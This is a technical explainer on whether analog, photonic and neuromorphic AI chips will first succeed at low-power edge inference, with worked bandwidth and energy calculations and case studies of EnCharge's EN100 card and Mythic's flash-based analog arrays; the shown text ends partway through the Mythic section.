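# Edge inference as the entry point for analog, photonic and neuromorphic AI hardware

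## Why inference asks less of a chip than training, and the edge less than a data centre

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), digital chips that carry out many multiplications at once on numbers they fetch from a separate memory. Analog chips instead compute with voltages and currents, photonic chips with light, and neuromorphic chips with circuits that loosely imitate nerve cells. Their developers hope to do the same work with much less energy. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by making repeated small corrections over large amounts of data. Inference runs the model once its weights are set, either in a data centre or on an edge device, meaning a computer at the place of use, such as a phone, laptop, car, robot or sensor.

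Many engineers expect these unconventional chips to find their first AI market in low-power inference on edge devices. They are predicting both that the chips will be used for inference before training and that they will be used in edge devices before data centres. The first prediction could be right and the second wrong, since a chip that only does inference might still sell to data centres first. People often draw a policy conclusion from the two predictions together, that capability spread over many small devices is harder to track than capability in a few training clusters.

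### Who expects this, and in what form

In *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) consider "real-time, low-power inference with off-chip learning" the most promising near-term use of neuromorphic processors. With off-chip learning, GPUs train the model and the neuromorphic chip only runs it, which keeps the chip simple and lets developers keep using mature training software. The paper's suggested uses are physical, such as navigation for small robots, and one example is an insect-size drone controlled by an Intel chip. Katti and colleagues think neuromorphic chips are unlikely to be used alongside NVIDIA's GPUs in data centres soon, because the field lacks the hardware, the software and the ability to serve many users at once that this would require.

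*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) makes nearly the same forecast on less flattering grounds. It gives neuromorphic hardware the realistic near-term role of "edge inference of small or distilled models" (a distilled model is a small one trained to imitate a larger one), partly because energy and response time matter most at the edge and partly because "absolute model quality matters least" there. The largest language models shown in neuromorphic form are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than those companies now deploy, so the forecast rests as much on ruling out larger models as on the hardware's suitability for the edge.

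Neither forecast covers photonic processors. Patel and Singh expect light to be useful first for carrying data between chips, and they note that most companies that set out to compute with light have found their nearest market in communication.

A chip that succeeds at the edge might never move beyond it, although the idea of an entry point assumes that it will. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (Mehonic, Ielmini and colleagues, 2024) treats the energy use of data centres and the running of AI on low-power devices as two somewhat separate problems. A method that recognises speech on a few milliwatts might not scale up to the largest models, and one that reduces the energy use of those models might be useless on a low-power device.

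The tracking claim starts from existing compute thresholds, which attach duties to training a model but not to running it, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*. Ansari adds that compression moves capability onto consumer hardware, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes the same shift towards local or privately controlled machines. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud providers could track unusually large amounts of inference, because closed models run on their servers. A robot that runs its own model has no such intermediary. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), most proposals for building oversight into hardware also target training. The tracking claim does not depend on the type of chip, though, since an ordinary digital phone already raises the same problem.

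### The three families

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as an electrical property of a memory cell, such as its conductance. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows of a grid of these cells. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell equals voltage times conductance, and the currents add up on a shared column wire, so each column outputs a sum of products. This saves energy because the weights stay in place. The overhead comes from the converters that turn numbers into voltages and currents back into numbers. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, warn that converters, calibration and imperfect devices can cancel the energy saving across the whole system. A fixed grid also wastes space. A layer of 100 by 100 weights on an array of 128 by 128 cells leaves nearly 40% of the cells idle.

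A photonic processor uses beams of light as inputs. The most common circuit is a mesh of Mach–Zehnder interferometers, small devices that split a beam, delay one half slightly with a heater and merge the halves again. The heater settings act as the weights. Beams of different colours can share one channel, so the circuit can do several multiplications at once. The multiplication itself uses very little energy, but Patel and Singh report that modulators, converters and light detectors take most of the energy and chip area, that noise limits precision, and that the weights have to be stored in electronic memory because no practical optical memory exists.

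A neuromorphic chip puts memory beside many small units that exchange short pulses, called spikes, and mostly work only when an input changes. When a camera points at an empty corridor, for example, most units stay idle and use little power. This advantage shrinks as spikes become more frequent, because routing them takes more energy. Some neuromorphic chips are digital and others are analog. Furber (2023), in *Digital neuromorphic technology*, says that digital chips behave repeatably and can use the most advanced manufacturing processes, while analog chips have an intrinsic energy advantage. Katti and colleagues count an analog in-memory chip from IBM as neuromorphic, so their forecast also covers part of the analog family.

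### What training adds to a multiplication

All three families try to multiply a matrix by a list of numbers efficiently. Each layer of a neural network holds its weights in a matrix W, which is a grid of numbers. The layer takes a list of numbers x as input and produces the output y = Wx. To compute each output, the chip multiplies every input by a weight and adds the results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has one million weights, so each input list requires a million multiplications and about a million additions. Inference repeats this layer after layer, with steps in between that need less computation, and never changes the weights.

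Training begins with the same forward pass and then compares the model's output with the right answer. Next comes a backward pass. If e is the error signal at a layer's output, the chip computes Wᵀe (the same matrix, with rows and columns exchanged) to hand the error back to the layer before. It also computes exᵀ, which gives every weight its own share of the blame. Each weight then moves a little:

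W ← W − η·exᵀ

where η is a small step size. The backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. That is the origin of the usual estimate, which Patel and Singh apply, of six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, it gives about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Running the model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token.

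Training's demands on memory and precision are harder to meet than its extra arithmetic. The formula for the update contains x, so every layer's input, or activation, has to stay in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into corrections, usually stores additional values for every weight. Xu and colleagues add that training is more sensitive to numerical error. If a memory cell can hold one of 16 levels between −1 and 1, neighbouring levels lie about 0.13 apart, and a correction of 0.0001 is lost to rounding. A thousand such corrections in the same direction, applied one at a time, are also lost, although together they should move the weight by 0.1. Digital systems avoid this by multiplying in 16-bit numbers and adding up in 32-bit ones. Analog memory lacks that extra precision, and writing to it is slow and imprecise, problems IBM had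 to contend with when it tried to train models on analog memory.

There is a good physical reason to use analog hardware for inference before training. Because the weights stay fixed during inference, the owner can calibrate a chip once and spread that effort over everything the chip later does. The argument is weaker for digital neuromorphic chips. A few of them can learn on the chip, and immature training methods and software are a bigger obstacle for them than physics.

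### Why a finished model tolerates coarse numbers

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a small set of values. Going from sixteen bits to four reduces the number of possible values from 65,536 to 16 and shrinks an 8-billion-weight model from 16 gigabytes to 4. Patel and Singh report that GPTQ, a common method, compresses weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy and can quantize a 175-billion-weight model in a few GPU-hours.

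Models can tolerate this rounding for three reasons. Each output is a sum of many products, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel. The rounding happens once, after training, so a method like GPTQ can measure the resulting error and adjust other weights to compensate. The end result is often a choice, such as which token comes next, that small shifts in the scores don't change.

Activations are harder to round than weights. Patel and Singh note that in models with more than roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few fixed channels carry values around a hundred times larger than the rest, so naive 8-bit rounding seriously reduces accuracy. An analog or photonic chip has to pass these values through its converters too.

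Rounding also harms accuracy less than analog noise does, because a rounded weight is wrong by the same amount every time, while an analog weight can drift with age and temperature and vary slightly between reads. So the success of 4-bit digital models is encouraging for analog hardware, but it doesn't prove that a noisy chip will be accurate enough.

### Prefill, decode and the roofline bound

The belief that inference is less demanding than training predates large language models. At that time, data-centre inference usually ran on one chip while training needed a supercomputer, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). Language models have made the belief less true, because their inference has two phases that strain different parts of a chip.

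In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel. It fetches each weight once and uses it for every token of the prompt, so the work resembles training. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time and rereads the weights for each token. *FengHuang* (2025) finds that for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, decode reads roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill does. Batching many users' requests together reduces the number of reads per token, because the chip uses each weight it reads for one token per user.

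The roofline bound makes this exact. Let P be the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, B its memory bandwidth (the bytes per second it can read from memory) and I the number of operations it performs per byte read. Then

throughput ≤ min(P, B × I)

Memory bandwidth limits the chip's throughput when I is below P/B, and peak compute rate limits it when I is above that value.

A hypothetical chip has a peak of 10 trillion operations per second (10 TOPS) and a memory bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second, so it must perform at least 100 operations per byte read to reach its peak. It runs a model with 4 billion 8-bit weights, which occupy 4 gigabytes. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 8 billion operations. Decoding for one user therefore performs only 2 operations per byte, and bandwidth limits the chip to at most 200 billion operations per second, which is 2% of its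 peak, or 25 tokens per second.

| Work on the invented chip | Operations per byte | What limits it | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one user, 8-bit weights | 2 | bandwidth | 25 tokens per second |
| Decode, one user, 4-bit weights | 4 | bandwidth | 50 tokens per second |
| Decode, batch of 50 users, 8-bit weights | 100 | both equally | 1,250 tokens per second in total |
| Prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, 8-bit weights | 2,000 | arithmetic | 0.8 seconds |

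Doubling the chip's TOPS would not change either single-user row. Quantizing to 4 bits doubles the speed without new hardware.

The table makes the batch of 50 look better than it is, because it leaves out the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the model builds for each conversation and rereads at every token. Each user has a separate cache, so batching does not reduce that part of the traffic. The cache also suits analog memory poorly, because it changes with every token and an analog array works best when its contents stay fixed. An array that holds all of a model's weights removes the main traffic of decode, but another part of the system still has to handle the cache.

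### Where the edge is easier, and where it is harder

A GPU in a data centre can batch requests from many users to keep its arithmetic units busy, but a phone's chip has only one user's requests to work on. Digital chips are therefore at their weakest where keeping weights in place helps most, which is probably the best technical argument for targeting the edge before the data centre. Ma and Patterson reach a related conclusion about processing-in-memory, which puts small digital processors on the memory die. They judge it the worse option in data centres, partly because programmers must split a large model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. They call it plausibly viable on mobile devices, which run models with far fewer weights, shorter contexts and smaller batches. Their reasons concern digital circuits but carry over to analog arrays fairly well.

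In other respects, the edge is harder for a chip than a data centre is. Patel and Singh put a phone or laptop's power budget at roughly one to ten watts, with no active cooling and single-digit gigabytes of memory, which the model shares with the operating system. A model with 8 billion 4-bit weights can produce at most about 19 tokens per second on a flagship phone with 77 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 838 for a single user of NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU. Every major phone processor also includes a digital AI accelerator, so a newcomer has to beat a part that the phone maker has in effect already paid for.

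Photonic processors are the least suited to the edge. Patel and Singh cite Anderson and colleagues' analysis of language models on optical hardware, which found an energy benefit chiefly at large model and batch sizes, because the energy saved on multiplication exceeds the fixed energy used to convert between electricity and light only at that scale. Data centres run models and batches of that size. Analog arrays have a milder form of this problem because, as Xu and colleagues note, keeping them busy often requires batching too.

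### TOPS per watt

Makers of low-power chips often advertise TOPS per watt, the peak number of operations per second (in trillions) divided by the power drawn. If the invented chip is rated at 5 watts, its advertised figure is 2 TOPS per watt. During single-user decode it delivers only 0.2 TOPS, and its memory needs power as well. Ma and Patterson's ballpark figure for low-power memory is 17 gigabytes per second per watt, so 100 gigabytes per second takes about 6 watts. If the chip still draws its full 5 watts, the whole system delivers 0.018 TOPS per watt, around a hundredth of the advertised figure, and exceeds a phone's power budget.

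Precision can change a chip's measured efficiency just as easily. In a comparison by Katti and colleagues, IBM's analog research chip, HERMES, reaches 9.76 TOPS per watt in its low-precision mode and 2.48 in its high-precision mode, while the H100 GPU reaches 5.65. The analog chip is therefore more efficient than the GPU only if the application can tolerate the low-precision mode.

### What would count as a first win

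Sales of finished products that ship in quantity with the chip inside would count, but development kits and research grants would not. The market is small. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* quotes an estimate by Yole Group, a market research firm, of $28 million for the entire neuromorphic sensing and computing market in 2024. Yole forecasts about $822 million for 2029, a nearly thirtyfold rise in five years, but a forecast is not evidence of sales.

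An independently measured advantage on a real workload would also count, even before large sales. Xu and colleagues describe most of what such a measurement needs. Both chips in the comparison should reach the same accuracy, since an analog chip that needs a larger model to compensate for noise loses some of its advantage. The power figure should include memory, converters and the host processor, and it should come from working silicon, because many research results come from simulation. The baseline should be a low-power digital accelerator running a quantized version of the same model, but neuromorphic papers often use unoptimised code on an ordinary processor instead.

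Repeat customers would be the third kind of evidence. A company may buy a novel chip once out of curiosity or to show investors. A second, larger order suggests that the chip worked in a product, even with all the software trouble.

Any win in inference supports the claim that inference comes before training, as long as no comparable win in training came earlier. The claim that the edge comes before the data centre also depends on where the chips are sold. If a family of chips gets its first repeat orders from data centres, that counts against the claim, even if its makers talk mostly about phones. Tracking depends on different facts, mainly how many devices are in use and how large a model each can run.

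## EnCharge's EN100: analog computing for laptops and workstations

EnCharge AI, based in Santa Clara, California, grew out of research at Princeton University, where its chief executive, Naveen Verma, is a professor of electrical and computer engineering. In May 2025 the company announced the EN100, an accelerator card that uses analog in-memory computing to run trained models on laptops and workstations. The card is a fairly direct test of the prediction that analog hardware will reach edge devices before data centres. EnCharge chose laptops as its first market, and *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) lists the company's other targets as industrial automation, retail, logistics and defence, all outside data centres.

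Some analog chips, such as Mythic's, store each weight as an analog quantity in flash memory. The published designs from Verma's group keep the weights in ordinary digital memory and use analog circuits only to add up the products.

### One multiplication, step by step

The memory is SRAM (static random-access memory), the fast memory inside most processors. Each SRAM cell holds one bit. In a switched-capacitor array, the cells also have small capacitors, pairs of metal conductors that hold electric charge. *A Microprocessor implemented in 65nm CMOS with Configurable and Bit-scalable Accelerator* (2018) describes an early chip of this kind, in which the capacitors take up no extra area because each sits in the metal layers above its cell's transistors.

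The chip sends one bit of the input to each cell in a column, and the cell multiplies it by the weight bit it holds. This is easy, because the product of two bits is 1 only when both are 1. If the product is 1, the cell charges its capacitor to the supply voltage. If it is 0, the capacitor stays empty. Switches then connect all the capacitors in the column to a shared line, and the charge evens out. For N equal capacitors holding the products p₁ to p_N, the line settles at

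V = V_supply × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

so the voltage is proportional to the sum. Take a column of four cells with weights 1, 0, 1, 1 and inputs 1, 1, 0, 1. The products are 1, 0, 0, 1, so two of the four capacitors are full. With a supply of 0.8 volts, the line settles at 0.4 volts, which the converter reads as 2.

Weights and inputs usually have more than one bit. The 2018 chip spreads a weight's bits over several columns and feeds in the input's bits one at a time. To multiply a weight of 5 (101 in binary) by an input of 3 (011), it first applies the input's lowest bit, a 1, and gets 1, 0, 1 from the three columns, which is 5 in binary. The next bit is also a 1 and gives the same result, but counts double, so it adds 10. The top bit is 0 and adds nothing, so the total is 15. Digital circuits apply these place values after the converters have read the columns. Multiplying an 8-bit weight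 by an 8-bit input this way takes 64 one-bit products.

Later designs use fewer parts. In *CAP-RAM* (2021), eight SRAM cells share one capacitor, using it one at a time. *PICO-RAM* (2024) also uses its computing capacitors to turn the digital input into a voltage, so it needs no separate converter circuit at the input. Each bit of a four-bit input controls a group of 16, 8, 4 or 2 capacitors out of 32, so the input 10 (1010 in binary) charges 16 + 4 = 20 of them. When the charge evens out, the line sits at 20/32, or 10/16, of the supply voltage.

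### Why capacitors are less noisy than currents

Many analog arrays add currents instead of charges. In an SRAM version, a transistor in each cell sets the current, which varies with temperature, supply voltage and small manufacturing differences. The current also changes as the voltage on the shared line falls, so the sum stops being proportional to the number of active cells. *CAP-RAM* simulated a current-based array of 128 rows for comparison but activated only 64, because activating more would have pushed the transistors out of the range in which they deliver a steady current.

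A capacitor's value depends mainly on the size and spacing of its metal parts and on the insulator between them. Chip factories print those shapes very consistently, and temperature hardly affects them. In the formula above, only the ratio of the capacitances matters, so if every capacitor in a column comes out 5% too large, the final voltage doesn't change.

Only differences between neighbouring capacitors matter, and these mostly cancel over a long column. If each of 512 capacitors is off by a random 1% and half of them are fully charged, the error in the final voltage is about 0.01 × 0.5 / √512, or 0.02% of the full range. One step of a 9-bit converter is 0.2% of the range, about nine times as large.

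Some errors remain. A switch pushes a little stray charge onto the line when it turns off, and the amplifiers that pass voltages along add noise. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) describes a circuit that reduces the stray charge by using pairs of lines with opposite signals. The circuit applies the place values in analog form by halving the accumulated charge at each new input bit, which also halves the noise from earlier bits. Its capacitors can still be mismatched, so the paper simulates the mismatch and its effect on a small image-recognition network.

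### What the converter throws away

In *IMC-CLINIC*, Chen, Chen and Verma (2026) identify the analog-to-digital converter that reads the sum, rather than noise inside the array, as the main limit on precision in switched-capacitor designs. All three work at EnCharge.

A column of 512 one-bit products can have 513 different sums, from 0 to 512. An exact reading takes ten bits, because nine bits give only 512 values. The circuit that Chen and colleagues study handles four bits of the weight and four bits of the input at a time. If both are numbers from 0 to 15, the largest product is 225 and the largest column sum is 512 × 225 = 115,200, which would take 17 bits to read exactly. A 9-bit converter has 512 levels to cover the same range, so neighbouring levels are about 225 apart, and even the largest single product can be lost in rounding.

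Most of those levels also go unused. If the weights and inputs are random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 15, the average column sum is 28,800, with a standard deviation of about 1,200. Roughly 95% of the sums then fall within 2,400 of the average, a range that covers only about 21 of the 512 levels, so the nine-bit converter effectively provides between four and five bits of resolution. Longer columns make this worse, because the range of possible sums grows in proportion to the number of rows h, while the typical spread grows only with √h.

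A digital chip avoids the problem by using a wider adder, which would have needed more than 13 bits in the 2018 chip. That adder uses energy at every step, and avoiding it is one reason to add in analog form. Chen and colleagues note that a finer converter also takes more energy, which rises rapidly with resolution, and that its smaller steps are more sensitive to noise.

Designers can also shorten the columns. The converter's step is proportional to h/2ᵇ, where b is its number of bits, and a layer needs a number of readings proportional to 1/h. The total squared error is therefore proportional to (1/h) × (h/2ᵇ)², or h/4ᵇ. Cutting a column to a quarter of its length is worth one extra bit, at the price of four times as many readings. The results in *IMC-CLINIC* fit this closely. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, reaches the same perplexity of 9.04 with 128 rows and nine bits as with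 512 rows and ten bits. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

### Clipping, and the accuracy that remains

Clipping caps the largest weights and activations before the system converts them to whole numbers. Without it, a few extreme values set the scale, and ordinary values become numbers so small that they barely change the column sum. Capping both weights and activations at 60% of their maximum makes each converter step represent 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 times as much in the final output, but it introduces an error in every value above the cap.

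Earlier methods, designed for digital chips, set caps to keep the weights and activations themselves accurate. Chen and colleagues instead expressed the whole multiplication's error as a sum of three parts: errors in the individual weights and activations, the bias that builds up because clipped values all err in the same direction, and the converter's rounding. They minimised the total with Newton's method, which uses a function's slope and curvature to find its lowest point quickly. The best caps were typically between 50% and 70% of the maximum, much tighter than a digital chip would need. Finding them took 3 to 7 minutes per model on one GPU, about a tenth of the time their comparison grid search took.

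They tested the method in software that emulates a published SRAM circuit, not on a chip. Earlier measurements on silicon had closely matched simulations of this kind, so the emulation is probably a fair guide to the circuit. It may not be a fair guide to the EN100, whose published specifications don't give a converter resolution. The emulated arrays had 512 rows and 9-bit converters, with 8-bit weights and activations. The scores below are average percent accuracies on seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests.

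| Model | Digital, 16-bit | Analog, no clipping | Analog, grid search | Analog, IMC-CLINIC | Points still lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0 | 38.4 | 48.8 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 64.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.7 | 35.9 | 41.9 | 53.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | 44.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 | 4.7 |

Digital versions with the same 8-bit weights and activations scored within 0.2 points of the 16-bit ones, so almost all of the remaining loss comes from the converter. The loss is large enough that a buyer could get about the same accuracy from an ordinary digital chip running a model less than half the size. Llama 3.1 8B scores 64.6 on the emulated analog hardware, while Llama 3.2 3B scores 65.0 on digital hardware.

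Ten-bit converters reduce the accuracy loss for Llama 3.2 3B to 2.9 points, but noise increases it. When Chen and colleagues added random noise of a tenth of a converter step, accuracy with nine-bit converters fell from 57.5% to 55.3%. Noise of four tenths of a step lowered it to 42.1%.

### Training a model digitally to tolerate analog noise

A more thorough remedy is hardware-aware training, in which engineers train or retrain a model on GPUs while simulating the analog chip's errors. During each forward pass, the software rounds the sums as the converter would and adds random disturbances to the weights. The backward pass then corrects a clean, high-precision copy of the weights. After many repetitions, the weights work even when slightly disturbed, and the engineers load them onto the analog chip.

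The mathematics is simple for a single weight w. Let L(w) be the model's error and σ the typical size of the disturbance. The average error under noise is approximately

L(w) + ½ σ² L″(w)

where L″ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the error rises on either side of w. Suppose two settings of the weight give the same error without noise, but one has a curvature of 2 and the other 50. With σ = 0.1, noise adds 0.01 to the first and 0.25 to the second. Ordinary training has no reason to prefer either of them, whereas training with noise favours the flatter one.

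This method keeps all the training on digital hardware, which fits the prediction that analog chips will do inference first. But it needs suitable data and has to be repeated for each new model. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, note that the analog foundation models of Büchel and colleagues, which were trained this way, took billions of tokens to train. Laptop owners can't do that much training whenever they want to run a newly released open-weight model.

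Karfakis and Gupta therefore looked for ways to protect a model without retraining it. They first subtract the average input from every input and add its fixed contribution back digitally, so that the analog array handles only what varies. They then rotate the numbers, mixing them so that the peaks shrink but the overall size stays the same. The pair (8, 0), for example, becomes roughly (5.7, 5.7). The system stores rotated weights on the array and reverses the rotation digitally, so without analog errors the result would be unchanged. These steps add less than 1% to the model's operations.

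Their tests were all simulations, mostly of two memory types that store weights as conductances, phase-change memory and resistive memory (ReRAM). On simulated ReRAM with 6-bit converters, one day after programming, the language model Phi-4 scored 27.0% without protection and 72.2% with it, against 74.4% in ordinary digital arithmetic. An image-recognition model, ViT-B/16, went from 37.4% to 82.9%, against 84.5%. The method also came close to hardware-aware training:

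| Model | Unprotected analog | Hardware-aware training | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images), phase-change memory | 61.3 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| Phi-3-mini (language) | 72.9 | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (language) | 36.4 | 45.5 | 42.8 |

SRAM doesn't drift the way these memories do, so the results only partly apply to EnCharge's type of chip. Karfakis and Gupta simulated one SRAM array, modelled on *PICO-RAM*, with 144 rows and 4- or 6-bit converters. Unprotected models collapsed when a whole layer had to share one converter range, while the protected ones reached 71.3 to 79.4%. The simulation included rounding but no analog noise. Chen and colleagues also rotate weights and activations before clipping, but still lose 5 to 13 points on language models with longer columns.

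Small language models fare worse in both papers. In Karfakis and Gupta's tests with 6- and 8-bit converters, Phi-4 (14 billion weights) and Qwen3-8B came within 4 points of digital accuracy, but Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-1.7B had larger gaps. The smaller model of each family also loses more in *IMC-CLINIC*. This is a disadvantage for edge devices, where limited memory and power favour small models.

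### From 150 TOPS per watt to 24

EnCharge AI's *EN100* product page lists two versions of the card. One is an M.2 card, a thin module that fits inside a laptop, and the other is a workstation PCIe card with four of the same chips.

| | M.2 card | PCIe card |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | over 200 TOPS | about 1,000 TOPS |
| Power | up to 8.25 W | up to 40 W |
| Memory | 32 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | up to 68 GB/s | 272 GB/s |
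| Peak TOPS per watt (calculated) | about 24 | about 25 |

Verma has cited a much higher figure, 150 TOPS per watt, for matrix multiplication in published chips of this type, and says this is 15 to 30 times the efficiency of digital circuits. Chen and colleagues offer some support for the claim. They calculate 128 TOPS per watt for a research array at 8-bit precision, against 5 for a digital multiplier in a similar 28-nanometre process at the same voltage. But they derived the array figure from the 8,161 TOPS per watt its designers reported for one-bit operations, dividing by the 64 one-bit products in an 8-bit multiplication.

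The product page gives a value in between, up to 40 TOPS per watt at 8 bits for the chip's processing cores. Dividing 200 TOPS by each figure gives a rough estimate of where the power goes. The arrays would need 1.3 watts at 150 TOPS per watt, and the cores as a whole would need 5 watts at 40. The remaining 3.25 watts would go to memory, control circuits and everything else on the card. The estimate is rough because the 150 comes from other chips and Peddie notes that EnCharge has not stated the number format behind the 200 TOPS. By this estimate, even if the arrays used no power, the card would only improve from 24 to about 29 TOPS per watt.

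The EN100's 24 TOPS per watt is still good. It is about four times the H100's 5.65 in the comparison by Katti and colleagues, though both figures are peak ratings and the H100 also uses some of its power to run much faster memory. In its launch announcement, EnCharge claimed up to about 20 times better performance per watt than competing products, but it did not name the products or the workloads.

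### Why a 7-billion-weight model stops near ten tokens per second

In-memory computing saves the most when the whole model stays in the arrays, but SRAM is too bulky for that. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights has 56 billion bits. Storing them at the usual six transistors per cell would take 336 billion transistors, about four times as many as an H100 contains. Chen and colleagues accept that such a chip has to keep reloading weights from a separate memory when it runs a modern language model.

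The card's memory bandwidth therefore limits decode, just as it would on a digital chip. The model occupies 7 GB and the card reads at most 68 GB per second, so it can generate at most about 9.7 tokens per second. For the PCIe card, Peddie calculates a limit of roughly 8 tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits. EnCharge promises responses "faster than human reading" on its product page, and ten tokens per second may just about meet that. But the flagship phone in Patel and Singh's example has 77 GB/s of bandwidth, more than the card, so with a small enough model its decode limit would be higher.

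Each token takes 14 billion operations, so at ten tokens per second the card performs about 0.14 TOPS, less than a thousandth of its peak. To keep its arrays busy, it would need about 2,900 operations for every byte it reads. At 8 bits, prefill reaches that ratio only when the prompt is longer than about 1,500 tokens.

Speculative decoding can ease this limit. A small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. Models that use only some of their weights for each token would also run faster, and the card's 32 GB could hold a fairly large one. Chen and colleagues cite speculative decoding, long prompts from AI agents and the batching of many users as reasons to expect arithmetic to matter more in future.

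However, batching and heavy reuse of weights are data-centre techniques. *IMC-CLINIC* opens with the gigawatts that AI companies plan to use, and its example of a system in which computing dominates energy use is a cloud accelerator. For language models, then, the physics of SRAM-based analog chips gives little support to the idea that they will be adopted first at the edge, and may even favour the data centre.

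Image recognition suits the EN100 better. ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, so even if the card reloaded all of them for every picture, its bandwidth could support some 2,600 pictures per second. Peddie reports that EnCharge works with the US Department of Defense and defence contractors on battery-powered autonomous systems, and expects robots to follow. Low-power arithmetic would be more useful in a machine with several cameras than in a laptop that runs a chatbot.

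### Energy per token, at the edge and in a batch

If the M.2 card draws its full 8.25 watts while producing 9.7 tokens per second, each token uses about 0.85 joules. The card may draw less during decode, because its arrays are mostly idle. Ma and Patterson estimate that low-power memory delivers roughly 17 GB/s per watt, so reading the weights alone would take 4 watts, or about 0.4 joules per token. The actual energy per token is probably between these two figures, if the card reaches its full bandwidth.

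Analog multiplication saves less than 1% of the energy per token. At 24 TOPS per watt, 14 billion operations use 0.0006 joules. They would use 0.0028 joules at the older digital multiplier's 5 TOPS per watt.

An H100 has about 3,350 GB/s of memory bandwidth and a maximum power of 700 watts. The table compares it with the EN100 on the same 7-billion-weight model at 8 bits. It assumes both run at full power and bandwidth, and that when the GPU serves a batch, it reads an additional 0.1 GB of key-value cache for each user's conversation. The figures are calculated from ratings, not measured, and real systems would do worse.

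| Hardware | Highest speed, all users together | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| EN100 M.2 card, one user | 9.7 tokens per second | 0.85 J |
| H100, one user | about 480 tokens per second | 1.5 J |
| H100, batch of 32 users | about 10,500 tokens per second | 0.07 J |

For a single user, the EN100 uses a little over half as much energy per token as the GPU. With two users the GPU uses less, and with 32 it uses about a twelfth as much as the EN100. Doubling the GPU's power figure to account for the rest of the server and the cooling moves the break-even point from two users to four. Saving energy on chat would therefore not be a good reason for a laptop owner to choose the EN100, though privacy or the ability to work without a network connection might be.

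The card's advantage is greater with long prompts. A 3,000-token prompt takes 42 trillion operations, which the card could in principle finish in 0.21 seconds with 1.7 joules. The older digital multiplier would need 8.4 joules for the arithmetic alone. An assistant that reads long documents and writes short answers would therefore benefit most, provided the card is accurate enough.

### The state of the product in November 2026

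According to Peddie, as of 12 November 2026 EnCharge had not published a price, a general sale date, shipment figures or benchmarks, and had not named any customers. The company says the first round of its early-access programme is full, and it has announced a second. Its launch announcement mentioned early partners without naming them and promised GPU-level computing "at a fraction of the cost" without giving a figure. Peddie classes the EN100 as a product that has not yet reached volume sales.

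EnCharge reports more than $144 million in funding. DARPA (the US military's research agency) and the Department of Defense paid for about five years of the university work. When EnCharge raised its latest round in February 2025, it planned to release its first products that year.

The EN100 has not yet met any of the three tests of a first win: sales in finished products, an independent measurement on a real workload, or repeat orders. The card gives limited support to the prediction about inference, since EnCharge designed it to run models and its researchers leave training to GPUs. It shows only that EnCharge is betting on the edge coming before the data centre.

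## Mythic: analog weights in flash memory, and the difficulty of selling to the edge

Mythic, an American company founded in 2012, makes analog in-memory chips that keep a model's weights in flash memory, which preserves a phone's files when the power is off. Its first chips store a small model permanently, whereas EnCharge's card has to keep reloading the weights of a large model. Mythic sold these first chips for cameras, drones and factory equipment, and its history shows how hard it is to sell a new kind of chip in that market.

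### How a flash cell multiplies

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra electrode, called a floating gate, sealed inside insulation. A high voltage pushes electrons onto the floating gate, where they can stay for years. The more electrons the gate holds, the less current the transistor passes at a given voltage. Ordinary flash storage sorts that current into a few widely spaced levels, while an analog chip uses many finer ones. The trapped charge sets the cell's conductance, which represents the weight.

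Suppose three cells on one wire have conductances of 20, 5 and 10 nanosiemens (billionths of a siemens, the unit of conductance) and receive inputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 volts. By Ohm's law, their currents are 2, 1 and 1 nanoamps. The currents add on the wire, so a converter at its end reads 4 nanoamps, the sum of each input multiplied by its cell's conductance. Conductance can't be negative, so a chip can store positive and negative weights in separate cells and subtract one current from the other.

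A real flash cell follows Ohm's law only roughly. IBM's HERMES chip, which uses a different type of memory, avoids a similar problem by keeping the voltage fixed and varying how long it is applied. An input of 100 turns the voltage on for 100 nanoseconds, which delivers twice as much charge as an input of 50.

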